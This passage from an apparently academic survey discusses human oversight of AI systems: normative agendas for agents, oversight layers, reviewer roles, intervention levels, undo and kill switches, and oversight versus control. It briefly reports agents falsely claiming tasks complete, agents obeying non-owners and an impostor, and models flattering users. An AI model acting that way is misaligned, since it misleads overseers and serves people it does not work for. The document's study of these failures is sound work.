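The university tutors who reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations were asynchronous overseers because the students had already read the answers. Faas and colleagues expect asynchronous oversight to become more common because periodic review can cover far more activity than live monitoring.

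### Agents that take many small actions

Baum and colleagues argue that neither live nor periodic review works for AI agents. In their imagined example, the head of a research group has an agent manage her professional correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention, handling dozens of items an hour. If she has to approve each item, she loses most of the time she hoped to save.

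She could also approve every item and still miss what is going wrong. Over a week the agent declines many meetings, each for a decent reason, such as a taken slot, an unfamiliar person or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, and their requests compete with older commitments to journalists and collaborators, so the refusals fall mainly on students who want supervision. She considers mentoring central to her job and would be dismayed by the pattern, but she cannot see it in any one refusal. Similarly, the agent has a plausible reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript, but after half a dozen messages a confidential draft has been shared much more widely than she would have allowed.

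A weekly summary might reveal both patterns, but only after the students have missed their meetings and the manuscript is out. Baum and colleagues add that reviewing the week does not by itself provide the standard for judging it. To respect her commitment to students, the agent needs some version of that commitment before it starts work.

### The normative agenda

Managers who delegate to people face a similar problem. They are usually advised to set goals and constraints beforehand and assess the results afterwards, advice that Baum and colleagues trace to Peter Drucker. This works partly because subordinates learn what matters from their training and colleagues, and managers can ask them whether they have understood. Neither is reliable with an AI agent. Baum and colleagues therefore want the person who delegates, whom they call the principal, to write a "normative agenda" setting out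 the considerations that matter. The agent follows the agenda, and the principal later checks the agent's conduct against it.

An agenda has four kinds of content. For the research-group leader, it might look like this:

- Purposes are what the agent should pursue and what takes priority in a conflict. It should answer correspondence promptly and protect her writing time, with urgent correspondence coming first.
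- Authorisation boundaries are limits on actions, data and contacts. It may decline meetings, but it may not send unpublished work outside the group.
- Considerations are values, duties and institutional norms to weigh where the rules leave a case open. Students have a claim on her time even when they ask late.
- Escalation triggers are conditions for handing a matter back to her. It must do so when it is unsure how to rank two requests, or when its refusals begin to concentrate on one group of people.

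The triggers connect anticipatory oversight to synchronous oversight. If the agent is about to refuse the same student for a third time, a trigger can send the request to the overseer while she can still accept it.

Much of this comes with her positions as a supervisor, a member of a university with confidentiality rules, and a recipient of a funder's money, so she does not have to invent all of it. These positions can conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a report to the funder is due. She also cannot reduce the agenda to a fixed list of rules, because a good reason in one case may fail in another. For example, she may be free to ignore unsolicited media requests until one comes from a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist.

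Baum and colleagues expect any first version of the agenda to be incomplete, so they describe a repeating process with three phases. In specification, the principal writes the agenda and may test it on simulated messages. At runtime, the agent acts, and its training, restrictions in its decision process and external barriers such as sandboxes keep it to the agenda. In inspection, the principal compares the record of the agent's actions with the agenda. The refusals to students would show her a commitment she had never put into words. Inspection can also reveal conflicts the agenda left unresolved, and it gives other people, such as the students, a chance to object. She then revises the agenda for the next round.

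Inspection is a form of audit, so it helps the students whom the agent turned away in the first week no more than an ordinary audit would have. The benefit starts in the second week, when the agent works under a better agenda and the new triggers can catch a refusal in time. Anticipatory oversight thus depends on review after the fact to find problems nobody foresaw, and Baum and colleagues present the two as complements.

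They set three conditions for the technology. The agenda must be articulable, meaning that its form preserves reasons and exceptions rather than reducing them to a closed list of rules or an opaque target. The agent's conduct must be inspectable by the person who has to inspect it, so a million machine-readable justifications would fail this condition even if all were correct. And the agenda must be modifiable, so that revisions reach the agent reliably and soon, without a full retraining each time.

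Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents meet these conditions in any demanding sense. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who deliberately provoked deployed agents and catalogued eleven ways they failed. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some reported a task as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The false reports are especially damaging here, because a principal who relies on them will be mistaken about what the agent has done. Baum and colleagues conclude that if effective oversight of high-risk agents requires anticipatory oversight, and present systems cannot support it, organisations should wait to deploy such agents.

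The first "if" is the weaker part of the case and rests on a philosophical argument. Baum and colleagues leave for future research how people would write agendas in practice and how much activity they could inspect before their attention failed. They also hold that keeping an agenda is a way of meeting one's responsibilities, but they concede that a documented agenda and a regular inspection schedule can turn into "oversight theatre", which satisfies a regulator without changing what the agent does. The work is also demanding, and a principal without time or good tools will probably do it badly.

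### Layers of an organisation

The research-group leader does all the oversight herself, but a hospital can divide the work, and Gaube and colleagues think it often must. They distinguish at least three layers. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, such as the report on one patient. Systemic oversight covers behaviour across many cases, and the people doing it can retrain the system or change how staff use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. For example, a compliance officer might use reports from patients to insist that the tool be retrained.

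Some faults are visible only from one layer. A radiologist can recognise a missed bleed but cannot tell from one scan whether the tool misses more bleeds in women than in men. Answering that question takes aggregate data, which a clinical safety officer may have. The layers therefore need to pass information to one another. If nobody receives the radiologist's reports, the radiologist corrects each error but the fault causing them remains. When the layers do share information, the radiologist overrides the output and reports a suspicious run of errors. The safety officer then examines the run, a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected uses and notifies the supplier.

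"Real-time" is a slightly misleading name for a layer, because layers and timings often coincide but are not the same thing. Gaube and colleagues describe compliance oversight as monitoring in real time too, and a systemic overseer who sets a threshold in advance is doing anticipatory work. Adding layers also has a drawback. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found that two designated overseers might each leave the job to the other.

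In 2021, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum published a grid that classifies oversight of autonomous weapons separately by time and layer. Its columns are the periods before, during and after a weapon's deployment. Its rows are a technical layer (the device), a sociotechnical layer (the people working with it) and a governance layer (the institutions that supervise them). The table fills in the grid with arrangements from the Dutch armed forces.

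| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | A United Nations or NATO mandate for the mission | The military's process for selecting targets | An evaluation for parliament |
| Sociotechnical | Rules of engagement | An air controller who directs the release of weapons | A report on each use of a weapon, which goes to the public prosecutor |
| Technical | The setting that determines how freely the weapon may fire | Guidance that corrects some missiles in flight | An assessment of the damage |

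Every cell has an entry for conventional weapons, but the top middle one is weak because the armed forces run the targeting process themselves and no independent institution monitors it. With a fully autonomous weapon, the centre cell becomes empty because people still set the weapon's goals, but nobody directs the actions it takes to reach them. These gaps also weaken the right-hand column, since a parliament reviewing a mission has no independent record of what happened during it.

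*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) extends the columns to AI systems in general, as design, operation and review. A weapon's deployment is short, whereas a CT tool may run for years, so "after" here means after the actions under review, even if the system is still running. A hospital that fills in the grid may well find the same weak cell. It approves the tool beforehand, and a regulator may investigate a disaster afterwards, but during operation the hospital's own staff are likely to be the only people monitoring the tool.

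### Relations among the people around the system

A chart of oversight layers shows who should report to whom, but not whether those people talk to each other. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships among people than on the fit between one person and one machine. Her argument mainly concerns relationships among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect.

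Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law comes from networks of interaction, not just from what one person knows. If so, an overseer's ability to spot a bad output depends partly on colleagues. AI may weaken those ties. For example, a radiologist who sees a precise score may no longer ask a colleague for a second opinion. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 percent more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. People who get used to such agreement may become less willing to hear criticism. Relations with developers also matter because professionals can help select data and monitor models, and neither group does this upstream work well alone.

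The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. A finding about flattering chatbots does not show that radiologists with a scoring tool consult each other less, or that they miss more bleeds as a result. The tutors' experience offers some support. They complained of having little connection with the students or with one another, and when Faas and colleagues added a feature for sharing conversations with fellow tutors, the tutors valued the sense of community and wanted to extend it to the students. Their response does not show that they also noticed more of the assistant's mistakes.

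### What the human is for

Most of the discussion so far has assumed that an overseer's purpose is to prevent harm from the system's mistakes. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, found that lawmakers who require a human rarely specify what the human should do and may have quite different reasons for wanting one. Their list of nine roles, which can overlap, covers anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision.

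| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt a result to the individual, or counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate that assumes a blood transfusion, because the patient refuses one |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | A judge explains the length of a sentence |
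| Dignitary | Ensure that the system does not reduce a person to data | A court keeps human judges even if an algorithm predicts reoffending better |
| Accountability | Answer for the result, or take the blame | A doctor has the final say over software's advice and is liable for the decision |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risk | A reviewer's presence satisfies a policy, whether or not the review achieves anything |
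| Friction | Slow the process down | A trader must approve each high-frequency trade |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Drivers stay in automated trucks |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

The most familiar reason for human oversight is to correct a system's errors. Michigan's unemployment agency once used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and, if they did not respond, to begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds, without human involvement. An audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent when a human reviewer took part. This was not a controlled comparison, and 44 percent is still a high error rate, but the difference makes it easy to see why the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud.

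The roles require different powers. According to Crootof and colleagues, a person assigned to correct errors must be able to change the result. One assigned to justify decisions needs to understand how the system reached them, but doesn't need the power to change them. One assigned to absorb liability may need only to be present. A doctor using a CT tool that explains its scores in detail but locks its reports could therefore explain a diagnosis to the family but be unable to correct a wrong one.

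An automated truck with a person at the wheel raises the same problem. If the person is there to correct the truck's errors, the company has to keep them alert and give them enough warning to react. If the aim is to save a driver's job, employing them is enough. If the company wants someone to blame after a crash, the driver doesn't need to be alert. Someone watching the truck from outside couldn't tell which purpose the driver serves. Crootof and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to declare the role they intend, though they suspect that few would admit to wanting someone to blame.

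People may also present one purpose of oversight as another. Doctors and lawyers have an interest in keeping their work, and they can easily argue that a professional must stay involved to catch mistakes. Sometimes they are right. But if the concern is mistakes, another remedy is to require better algorithms, and people who debate job protection in terms of safety are likely to overlook that option.

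How much each role matters depends on the setting. A defendant awaiting sentence arguably has a claim to a human decision, even if a human judge predicts reoffending less accurately than a machine. No such claim arises when a system decides whether to shoot down an incoming missile. A friction role might suit share trading, where speed itself can cause harm, but adding friction would be a poor reason to delay a scan that may show a bleed.

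Which timing is adequate also depends on the purpose of oversight. With a well-kept agenda, the secretary agent may wrongly refuse fewer students than a busy professor would, so anticipatory oversight could serve the corrective purpose well. But when the agent does refuse a student, no person has considered that decision. On the strong version of the dignitary argument that Crootof and colleagues describe, human involvement is itself a form of respect, so a person would have to look at the request before the refusal went out. On the weaker version, the student must be able to supply missing context and contest the result, so it might be enough for a professor to read complaints on Friday, if the professor can still find the student an hour.

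## Kinds of intervention

A professor whose AI agent has declined a student's request for a meeting can overrule that refusal, have the agent pass every student's request to her until the end of term, or take away its permission to decline meetings. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) sorts such interventions into six levels by the mental effort they demand, especially the amount of planning.

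### Six levels of effort

At each level, AI can either control something continuously or decide separate cases. Herrmann's main example of continuous control is a car that parks itself. His examples of separate decisions include software that warns of a failing pump when the pressure fluctuates, and a warehouse system that reorders goods. He takes the parking example only as far as level 3, so the car's entries for levels 4 to 6 extend his example.

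| Level | What the person does | Self-parking car | Pump warning or reorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interrupts the process or rejects the decision | Pauses the car until a group of small children has passed | Ignores the warning, or holds an order until a storm is over |
| 2 | Takes detailed control or changes the decision | Parks by hand to keep the wheels off the soil around a tree | Changes the quantity or date of one order |
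| 3 | Temporarily changes data, thresholds or rules | Makes the car change direction further from the tree this time | Raises the pressure threshold for this warning |
| 4 | Makes a change to explore its effects | Tries a wider margin to see whether the car can still park | Checks whether the higher threshold would still have caught past failures |
| 5 | Shapes a future period or type of case | Sets a wider margin for the week of some roadworks | Delays one type of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
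| 6 | Acts on several linked processes or cases | Holds back two cars that share a driveway | Holds an order until a court rules, although other deliveries depend on it |

At level 1, the person mainly has to plan when the AI should resume. At level 2, they rely mostly on routines they already have. At level 3, they have to guess what a changed setting will do. At level 4, they are unsure of their guess, so they have to watch the result and adjust. Feedback comes even later at level 5, and at level 6 a change in one place can cause problems in another.

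The same act can belong to different levels. A plant operator who dismisses the pump warning is at level 1. She is at level 4 if she dismisses it with a spare pump standing by and watches how long the old one lasts to learn whether the warnings are reliable.

A higher level does not mean a stronger intervention, since dismissing a warning takes only a moment but could flood the plant. Herrmann derived the order from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested it with people. The order of levels 2 and 3 seems the most doubtful, because a driver who takes the wheel has to steer continuously, while changing a threshold may mean altering one number. Steering is largely routine for a practised driver, but perhaps not for someone who has relied on automated parking for years.

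### Interventions that end

For Herrmann, an intervention is always temporary. After a set time or a particular event, the system takes over again with its usual settings, though the consequences of the intervention may last, as when a smaller order leaves a shelf empty.

An intervention differs from an emergency shutdown. Some truck drivers switch off their automatic brake assistant near motorway entrances because it brakes when they don't want it to, as cars merge close in front of the truck. Sometimes they forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that would suspend the assistant for a preset time and signal when it came back on. He adds that restarting a system after a complete stop can be slow and costly, so people tend to put up with a bad process or find a way around it.

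An intervention also differs from reconfiguration, which permanently changes the system. Herrmann's example is an office coffee machine with a knob for adding more water. Turning the knob is an intervention if it affects only one cup and the next person still gets the usual coffee. If it changes every later cup, it reconfigures a machine that other people rely on. But when almost everyone turns the knob, the preset itself should change. Similarly, if a fraud-detection system wrongly suspects nearly everyone with dual citizenship, clearing them one at a time leaves the fault in place. Herrmann therefore wants organisations to record interventions and look for repeated ones.

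This distinction is hard to apply at Level 5. A rule that delays certain orders until a supplier updates its warranties is temporary only if the supplier eventually updates them. Without an end date, the rule could become a reconfiguration that nobody approved.

Gaube and colleagues use "intervention" more broadly, so that it also covers escalation and retraining. A clinical safety officer who gets the supplier to retrain the CT tool has intervened in their sense but not in Herrmann's. The choice of sense affects who counts as an overseer, because the Dagstuhl definition requires overseers to intervene. In Herrmann's narrower sense, someone who can act only on the tool as a whole would not qualify, though she might prevent more harm than any one radiologist.

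The wide sense of "intervention" is therefore better for deciding who is overseeing, while the narrow sense is better for reading the records. For example, if a hospital reports 400 corrected scans and one retraining as "401 interventions", it is hard to ask why the retraining did not come sooner. Escalation does not fit either sense well, because flagging a case changes nothing until someone with more power acts on it.

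### Target, scope and reversibility

An overseer who has found a problem also has to choose what to act on. With the CT tool, she could rewrite a report, which changes the output, or have the supplier retrain the system. She could also train radiologists who trust low scores too much, or persuade the hospital to require a second reader for unflagged scans. The right choice depends on the cause of the problem. If the tool flags bleeds correctly but hurried radiologists overlook the flags, retraining the tool will not help.

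An overseer can intervene narrowly or widely on most of these targets, for example by asking one colleague to reread one scan or by changing how the whole department reads scans. A wide change affects the safety of more patients, for better or worse, so a new department-wide threshold deserves more checking than a correction to one report.

Sometimes a system does not allow an overseer to intervene at the scope they want. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). It restored access in stages over the following weeks.

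An overseer may be able to reverse her own intervention but not what the AI has already done. A hospital can suspend the CT tool today and restore it tomorrow, but suspending it does nothing for a patient who has already gone home with a bleed. When a mistaken suspension would do little harm and a missed bleed would do permanent harm, an overseer has good reason to act on weak evidence. She has less reason to do so when stopping is itself dangerous. Perez points out that an escalator that halts suddenly can injure the people on it.

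### Being able to act, and in time

Gaube and colleagues set two preconditions for a successful intervention, capability and feasibility. Capability covers the overseer's authority, skill, willingness to act, grasp of the situation and coordination with colleagues. Feasibility is whether a suitable action is available in the circumstances, which depends on how much time and effort the action takes, what it costs, how often the overseer has to repeat it, and what happens if it is wrong.

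The plant operator may have permission to dismiss a pump warning and know enough about pumps to do so, but still order the repair because her manager would blame her for a breakdown. Herrmann expects many employees to reject an AI's result only if their organisation backs them. The operator may also be fully capable but have no feasible option, for example if the pump will fail within the hour and the spare arrives tomorrow.

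People may fail to intervene even when they have the authority and the action is easy. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez reports that riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may use. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the intervention was feasible, but the riders were probably unwilling to act or did not understand what was happening.

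Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. They found no stop in about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, such as the authority to stop the system. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly technical capacity. The 80 percent figure probably exaggerates how rarely people intervene, since a stop that prevents the harm altogether may leave no incident to record. The difference between types of harm is more useful, because it suggests that a better stop button would do little about many of the non-physical harms.

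### Interventions on AI agents

The most familiar intervention on an AI agent is refusing an approval prompt. The user can reject the proposed action (level 1 in Herrmann's taxonomy) or change it before it runs (level 2). Many users give up some of this control as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that experienced users interrupt agents more often, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. Experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. The figures do not show whether they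 catch as many mistakes this way.

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines 22 agent systems and distinguishes interruption, in which the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user does the work directly. In both cases, designers have to decide what happens to an action already in progress. For example, an agent halfway through moving files could abort at once, which may leave some in each folder, or finish the step that the user wanted to prevent.

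A pause also needs a rule for ending it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as suspending the agent until some condition resolves, after which it resumes from the same point. The definition allows a time limit, after which the agent resumes even if the condition hasn't resolved. If the condition is a person's approval, the time limit turns Baum and Laux's gate into a switch, because the action goes ahead if nobody responds.

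An overseer can remove some of an agent's permissions and let it continue the rest of its work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a rule of thumb that the Spanish data protection authority has adopted. Without human oversight, an agent should not combine processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive data, and taking autonomous action that affects people. The professor's agent does all three, because it reads messages from strangers, can open unpublished manuscripts and sends replies. She could block its access to the manuscripts and still have it schedule her meetings.

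This kind of control works without the agent's cooperation. Perez explains that a language model only produces a request to send an email, and a conventional program carries it out. Someone who revokes the program's password or closes its account stops the email from being sent, whatever the model produces.

An agent that stops when asked may also obey an impostor. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner, and the agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. Such an agent therefore needs a way to check who is asking. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats intervention as a privileged right, and an overseer's access as a target for attackers.

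### What an undo can restore

An agent's mistakes can affect both its own records and the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that developers can always return an agent's context, the information it has accumulated, to an earlier point by deleting what came later, but can only partly reverse its changes to the world. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an earlier context and environment together, but keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent's next try. Other systems compensate for actions they cannot erase. *POLAR* (2026) describes one that runs the compensating steps in reverse order when a task fails. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that reversing outside effects, such as payments, is rarer still.

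Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose classifying each action by how far it can be undone and using the class to decide when the agent must ask. The examples in the table apply their classes to the professor's agent.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act alone | Reading the calendar |
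| R1 | Restoring a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private draft with a saved copy |
| R2 | A further step at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | Booking a train with a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3 | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Changing who can open a shared folder |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone | Sending a manuscript to a journalist |

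Exact restoration has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent undoing the action must already have the power to write that state back, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. For example, deleting a message sent to a journalist does not exactly restore the earlier state if the journalist has read it.

Undoing an agent's action can also cause damage. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had someone else add to it, and then restored the saved copy. The restoration erased the other person's work in every test. A more selective method removed only the agent's edit and kept the later work when the two were in separate paragraphs. When the agent and the other person had changed the same line, the method left the file unchanged, so a person would have to decide what to keep.

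Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that can change something, they put 115 in the irreversible class. These labels are provisional. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others were stricter. Since even someone who knows the scheme well disagreed with about half the labels reviewed, an organisation should probably check the important ones against its own systems before letting an agent act without asking for approval.

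### When the work has moved on

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an overseer's powers include overriding or reversing an output and halting a system "in a safe state". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that such tools will work reliably on agents. Someone must specify in advance what should trigger a kill switch, and agents meet situations that nobody foresaw. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and after an irreversible action there may be none. The objection to kill switches applies most strongly to automatic ones. A person can stop an agent for a reason nobody anticipated, but only after noticing that something is wrong, and a fast agent may have finished by then.

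Delegation makes stopping harder still. Suppose the professor's agent asks an AI travel agent to arrange a conference trip, and that agent passes the hotel booking to a third agent. If she stops her own agent, the other two may continue with the instructions they already have. Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave activity running elsewhere. To end the whole task, someone has to know which agents received part of it and have authority over each of them. The Singapore report leaves to future work how to retire agents safely, including how to terminate sub-agents and background tasks.

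*From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) defines precisely when a group of agents remains reversible. It assigns two values to each intervention *J* that a supervisor has authority to make. Risk(*J*) is the worst-case probability that a prohibited effect still occurs within a fixed period, and Service(*J*) is how much useful work continues. The supervisor sets a maximum risk ε and a minimum level of service *u*. The group remains reversible as long as at least one available intervention satisfies both Risk(*J*) ≤ ε and Service(*J*) ≥ *u*.

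The paper's example is a logistics network that must keep deliveries out of a closed region while serving the others. Suppose the supervisor will accept a 1 percent risk that a delivery still enters the region and wants at least 80 percent of normal service elsewhere. Shutting down every agent removes the risk but also the service. Blocking only the agent that planned the routes preserves 95 percent of the service but leaves a 10 percent risk, because other agents already have copies of its plan. If these are the only two options, the group is no longer reversible, even though the supervisor can still shut down every agent. "Reversible" here means that the supervisor can still prevent the harm selectively, not that a truck that has already arrived can be called back.

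## Oversight and control

Suppose a supervisor can shut down every agent in a delivery network but never checks what the agents are doing, while a colleague reads all their logs but cannot stop any trucks. The supervisor has some control over the network and the colleague has none, but researchers disagree about which of them has oversight. Some use the word only for watching and reviewing, while others hold that an overseer must be able to intervene to be effective.

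### Boards without power

The argument for keeping the terms apart comes from corporate governance. For *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight*, Cullen and Brennan (2017) interviewed 21 directors of investment funds. A fund is typically a company with its own board but no employees. The financial firm that launches it, called the promoter, designs the fund, selects its directors and generally has one of its own divisions manage the investments. The board is legally responsible but mostly approves decisions the promoter has already made. None of the directors used the word "control" for their role, and one said, "It's oversight; it cannot be control."

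Cullen and Brennan draw on Edward Herman's 1981 definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". For oversight, they draw on Kanda's description of it as monitoring what others do without doing things directly. Their own scheme combines whether people observe the work at first hand with whether they can act on it themselves.

| | Cannot act directly | Can act directly |
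|---|---|---|
| Observes at first hand | Monitoring: a manager at the promoter assesses the staff who run the fund | Control: the promoter replaces those staff |
| Observes from a distance | Oversight: the fund's board reviews outsourced work and asks the promoter for changes | Shareholder activism: investors withdraw their money |

The scheme describes fund boards well but is awkward elsewhere. Under it, a clinical safety officer who reviews the CT tool's monthly figures and can only report to the hospital's managers has oversight. If the managers then give her the power to suspend the tool, she no longer fits the definition, though most people would say she had become a better overseer. Interviews with directors who have little power are not enough to decide what to call people who have more.

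Cullen and Brennan's practical warning applies more easily to AI. Investors and regulators who assume that a board controls a fund may neglect their own checks. Patients who hear that a hospital has "human oversight" of its AI could similarly assume that somebody there can stop it.

### Control in operation, oversight afterwards

Manheim and Homewood adapt the distinction to AI. On their account, control is operational, meaning it works through the technology or the people using it, and it happens before or during the system's operation. Oversight is done through management policy or governance, or after the event, or both. A software rule that stops the CT tool from scoring children's scans is control, as is a radiologist's approval of each report before it goes out, while a monthly audit is oversight.

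They also divide oversight by how people take part and by what it achieves. In active oversight, people check the system continuously, while in passive oversight they step in only when prompted, for example by an alarm or a complaint. Either kind may be preventative or remedial. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour before release, is active and preventative. An alarm that alerts someone to abnormal scores is passive and preventative, and an appeal against an automated decision is remedial. Reports of accidents and near misses can help other organisations avoid similar events, though they do not remedy the original ones. Having to publish such reports also gives managers a reason to take care.

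Manheim and Homewood claim that oversight can prevent harm only through some form of control. When red-teamers find a flaw, for example, someone still has to change the system or restrict its use. One simple measure they suggest multiplies the rates of coverage, detection and remediation, so the result is zero if nothing is remedied, however good the detection. Suppose a senior radiologist audits 20 percent of the tool's scans, recognises 80 percent of the missed bleeds among them, and reaches half of those patients in time to help. Her audit remedies 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8 percent, of all the bleeds the tool missed.

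Control is possible without oversight. A car's fuel-injection system works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers fix its limits in advance. This works only if they can specify every situation where the limits must hold. Otherwise, someone has to judge cases as they arise, and sometimes that fails too. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a language model that changes the code of a complex program. A person watching live often cannot tell what a change will do, because even the program's developers may not know. Tests can catch some faults, but watching the model make the changes adds little.

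Manheim and Homewood define oversight as governance or as something that comes after the event, yet they describe active oversight as involving people in real time. A radiologist who watches the tool at work fits that description but not the definition. The best fix, which their own discussion suggests, is to call the watching oversight and the resulting action control. The radiologist then does both within a minute. This brings their view close to the Dagstuhl seminar's definition, on which an overseer monitors and intervenes, though the two still disagree about whether intervening needs a separate name.

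### Where the factory line ends

Whether a human intervenes before, during or after a system's operation depends on what one counts as the system. Manheim and Homewood illustrate this with an automated production line where a human quality checker passes or rejects each product. The same factory can be described in two ways. If the system is the machinery, it has finished its work when the product reaches the checker, who provides active oversight and remedies the machinery's mistakes. If the system is the whole factory, the product is still inside it, and the checker is a human in the loop who controls what comes out.

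The same ambiguity affects AI models. Some reasoning models produce an unacceptable idea in their intermediate text and then leave it out of the final answer. One could say that a second process oversees the first, but Manheim and Homewood prefer to treat the model as a single system with a built-in control. If the unacceptable idea reaches the user, they would say the control failed, whereas on the other view the underlying model never had one.

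Manheim and Homewood leave the choice of boundary to management but say it is more than a question of wording. Suppose the checker passes a faulty brake part. A manager who sees the checker as outside the system will probably ask why that person missed the fault, while one who includes the checker may also ask how fast the line was running and how many parts one person had to inspect. For most purposes, it seems sensible to draw the boundary where an output starts to affect people. For the CT tool, that is when a doctor can act on the report. Manheim and Homewood also want organisations to record, for each method of supervision, which risks it addresses, what the human does, what has to be true for it to work and how it can fail. A reader can then judge the arrangement whatever it is called.

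### Four practices under rival labels

Others put intervention at the centre of oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) define oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence the system's operation or effects. That influence includes intervening while the system runs, reversing faulty decisions and adjusting parameters. The definition allows for an overseer without such authority, but Sterz and colleagues think such a person could not be effective, because causal power is one of their four conditions for effectiveness. An overseer who can only observe, or whose stop button is broken, cannot prevent harm.

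Gaube and colleagues treat control as part of oversight, which they call "a control and safety layer". They model oversight as a control loop in which overseers observe the system, assess the risk, decide, act, and then observe the effect of their action.

The table applies each view to four practices. Manheim and Homewood themselves classify testing and appeals, but many of the other entries extend a definition to a practice that its proponents did not discuss.

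| Practice | Cullen and Brennan | Manheim and Homewood | Sterz and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live override | Control | Control, prompted by active oversight | Oversight | Real-time oversight |
| Log audit | Oversight, if the auditor can only report | Oversight after the event | Oversight, if the auditor can have decisions reversed or settings changed | Systemic oversight, if it can lead to changes |
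| Pre-deployment testing | Monitoring, or control if the tester can block the release | Active preventative oversight | Probably an engineering task outside oversight | Part of wider risk management, since the system is not yet in use |
| Appeal by an affected person | Control by the official who can change the decision | Remedial oversight | Oversight by the official who can reverse the decision | Oversight only if reviewing appeals is someone's assigned role |

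The views conflict most clearly over the live override, which is the standard case of oversight on two of them and a case of control on the others. They divide differently over pre-deployment testing. Manheim and Homewood include it in oversight, whereas Baum and colleagues limit human oversight to the time when a system is in operation and treat design reviews and audits as separate safeguards.

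These differences matter when someone has to show that oversight exists. A hospital that only audits its logs has oversight in Manheim and Homewood's sense, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects overseers to be able to override an output or halt the system. The hospital could therefore accurately say it has oversight and still mislead a reader who has the Act's meaning in mind. A log audit alone would not pass Baum and Laux's test, which requires overseers to be systematically prepared for the role and in a position to intervene. The university tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues are a borderline case because they could change the assistant only through the lecturer.

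The wider sense of oversight seems better for judging whether people are safe, because under it an organisation cannot claim to have oversight if it only watches. Manheim and Homewood's narrower terms are more useful for finding the missing part of an arrangement. With them, it is natural to ask which control will act on an audit's findings.

Machine-learning researchers also use "oversight" in another sense. "Scalable oversight" means supervising models whose work people cannot easily judge, often while the models are still in training. For example, a person who rates a model's answers may be unable to tell whether a long computer program is correct, so researchers might supply a second model that points out possible mistakes. The ratings then influence how the first model behaves after its release. A developer can do a great deal of scalable oversight without anyone overseeing the model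 when a hospital uses it. Manheim and Homewood would probably class this work as control, since they treat training on human feedback as a constraint that developers impose before operation.

### Meaningful human control

So far, control has meant the power to affect what a system does. A person can have that power and use it blindly, for example by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Campaigners and governments debating autonomous weapons therefore began to demand "meaningful" human control, so that people would remain in charge of decisions to use lethal force and responsible for them. But policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what this required.

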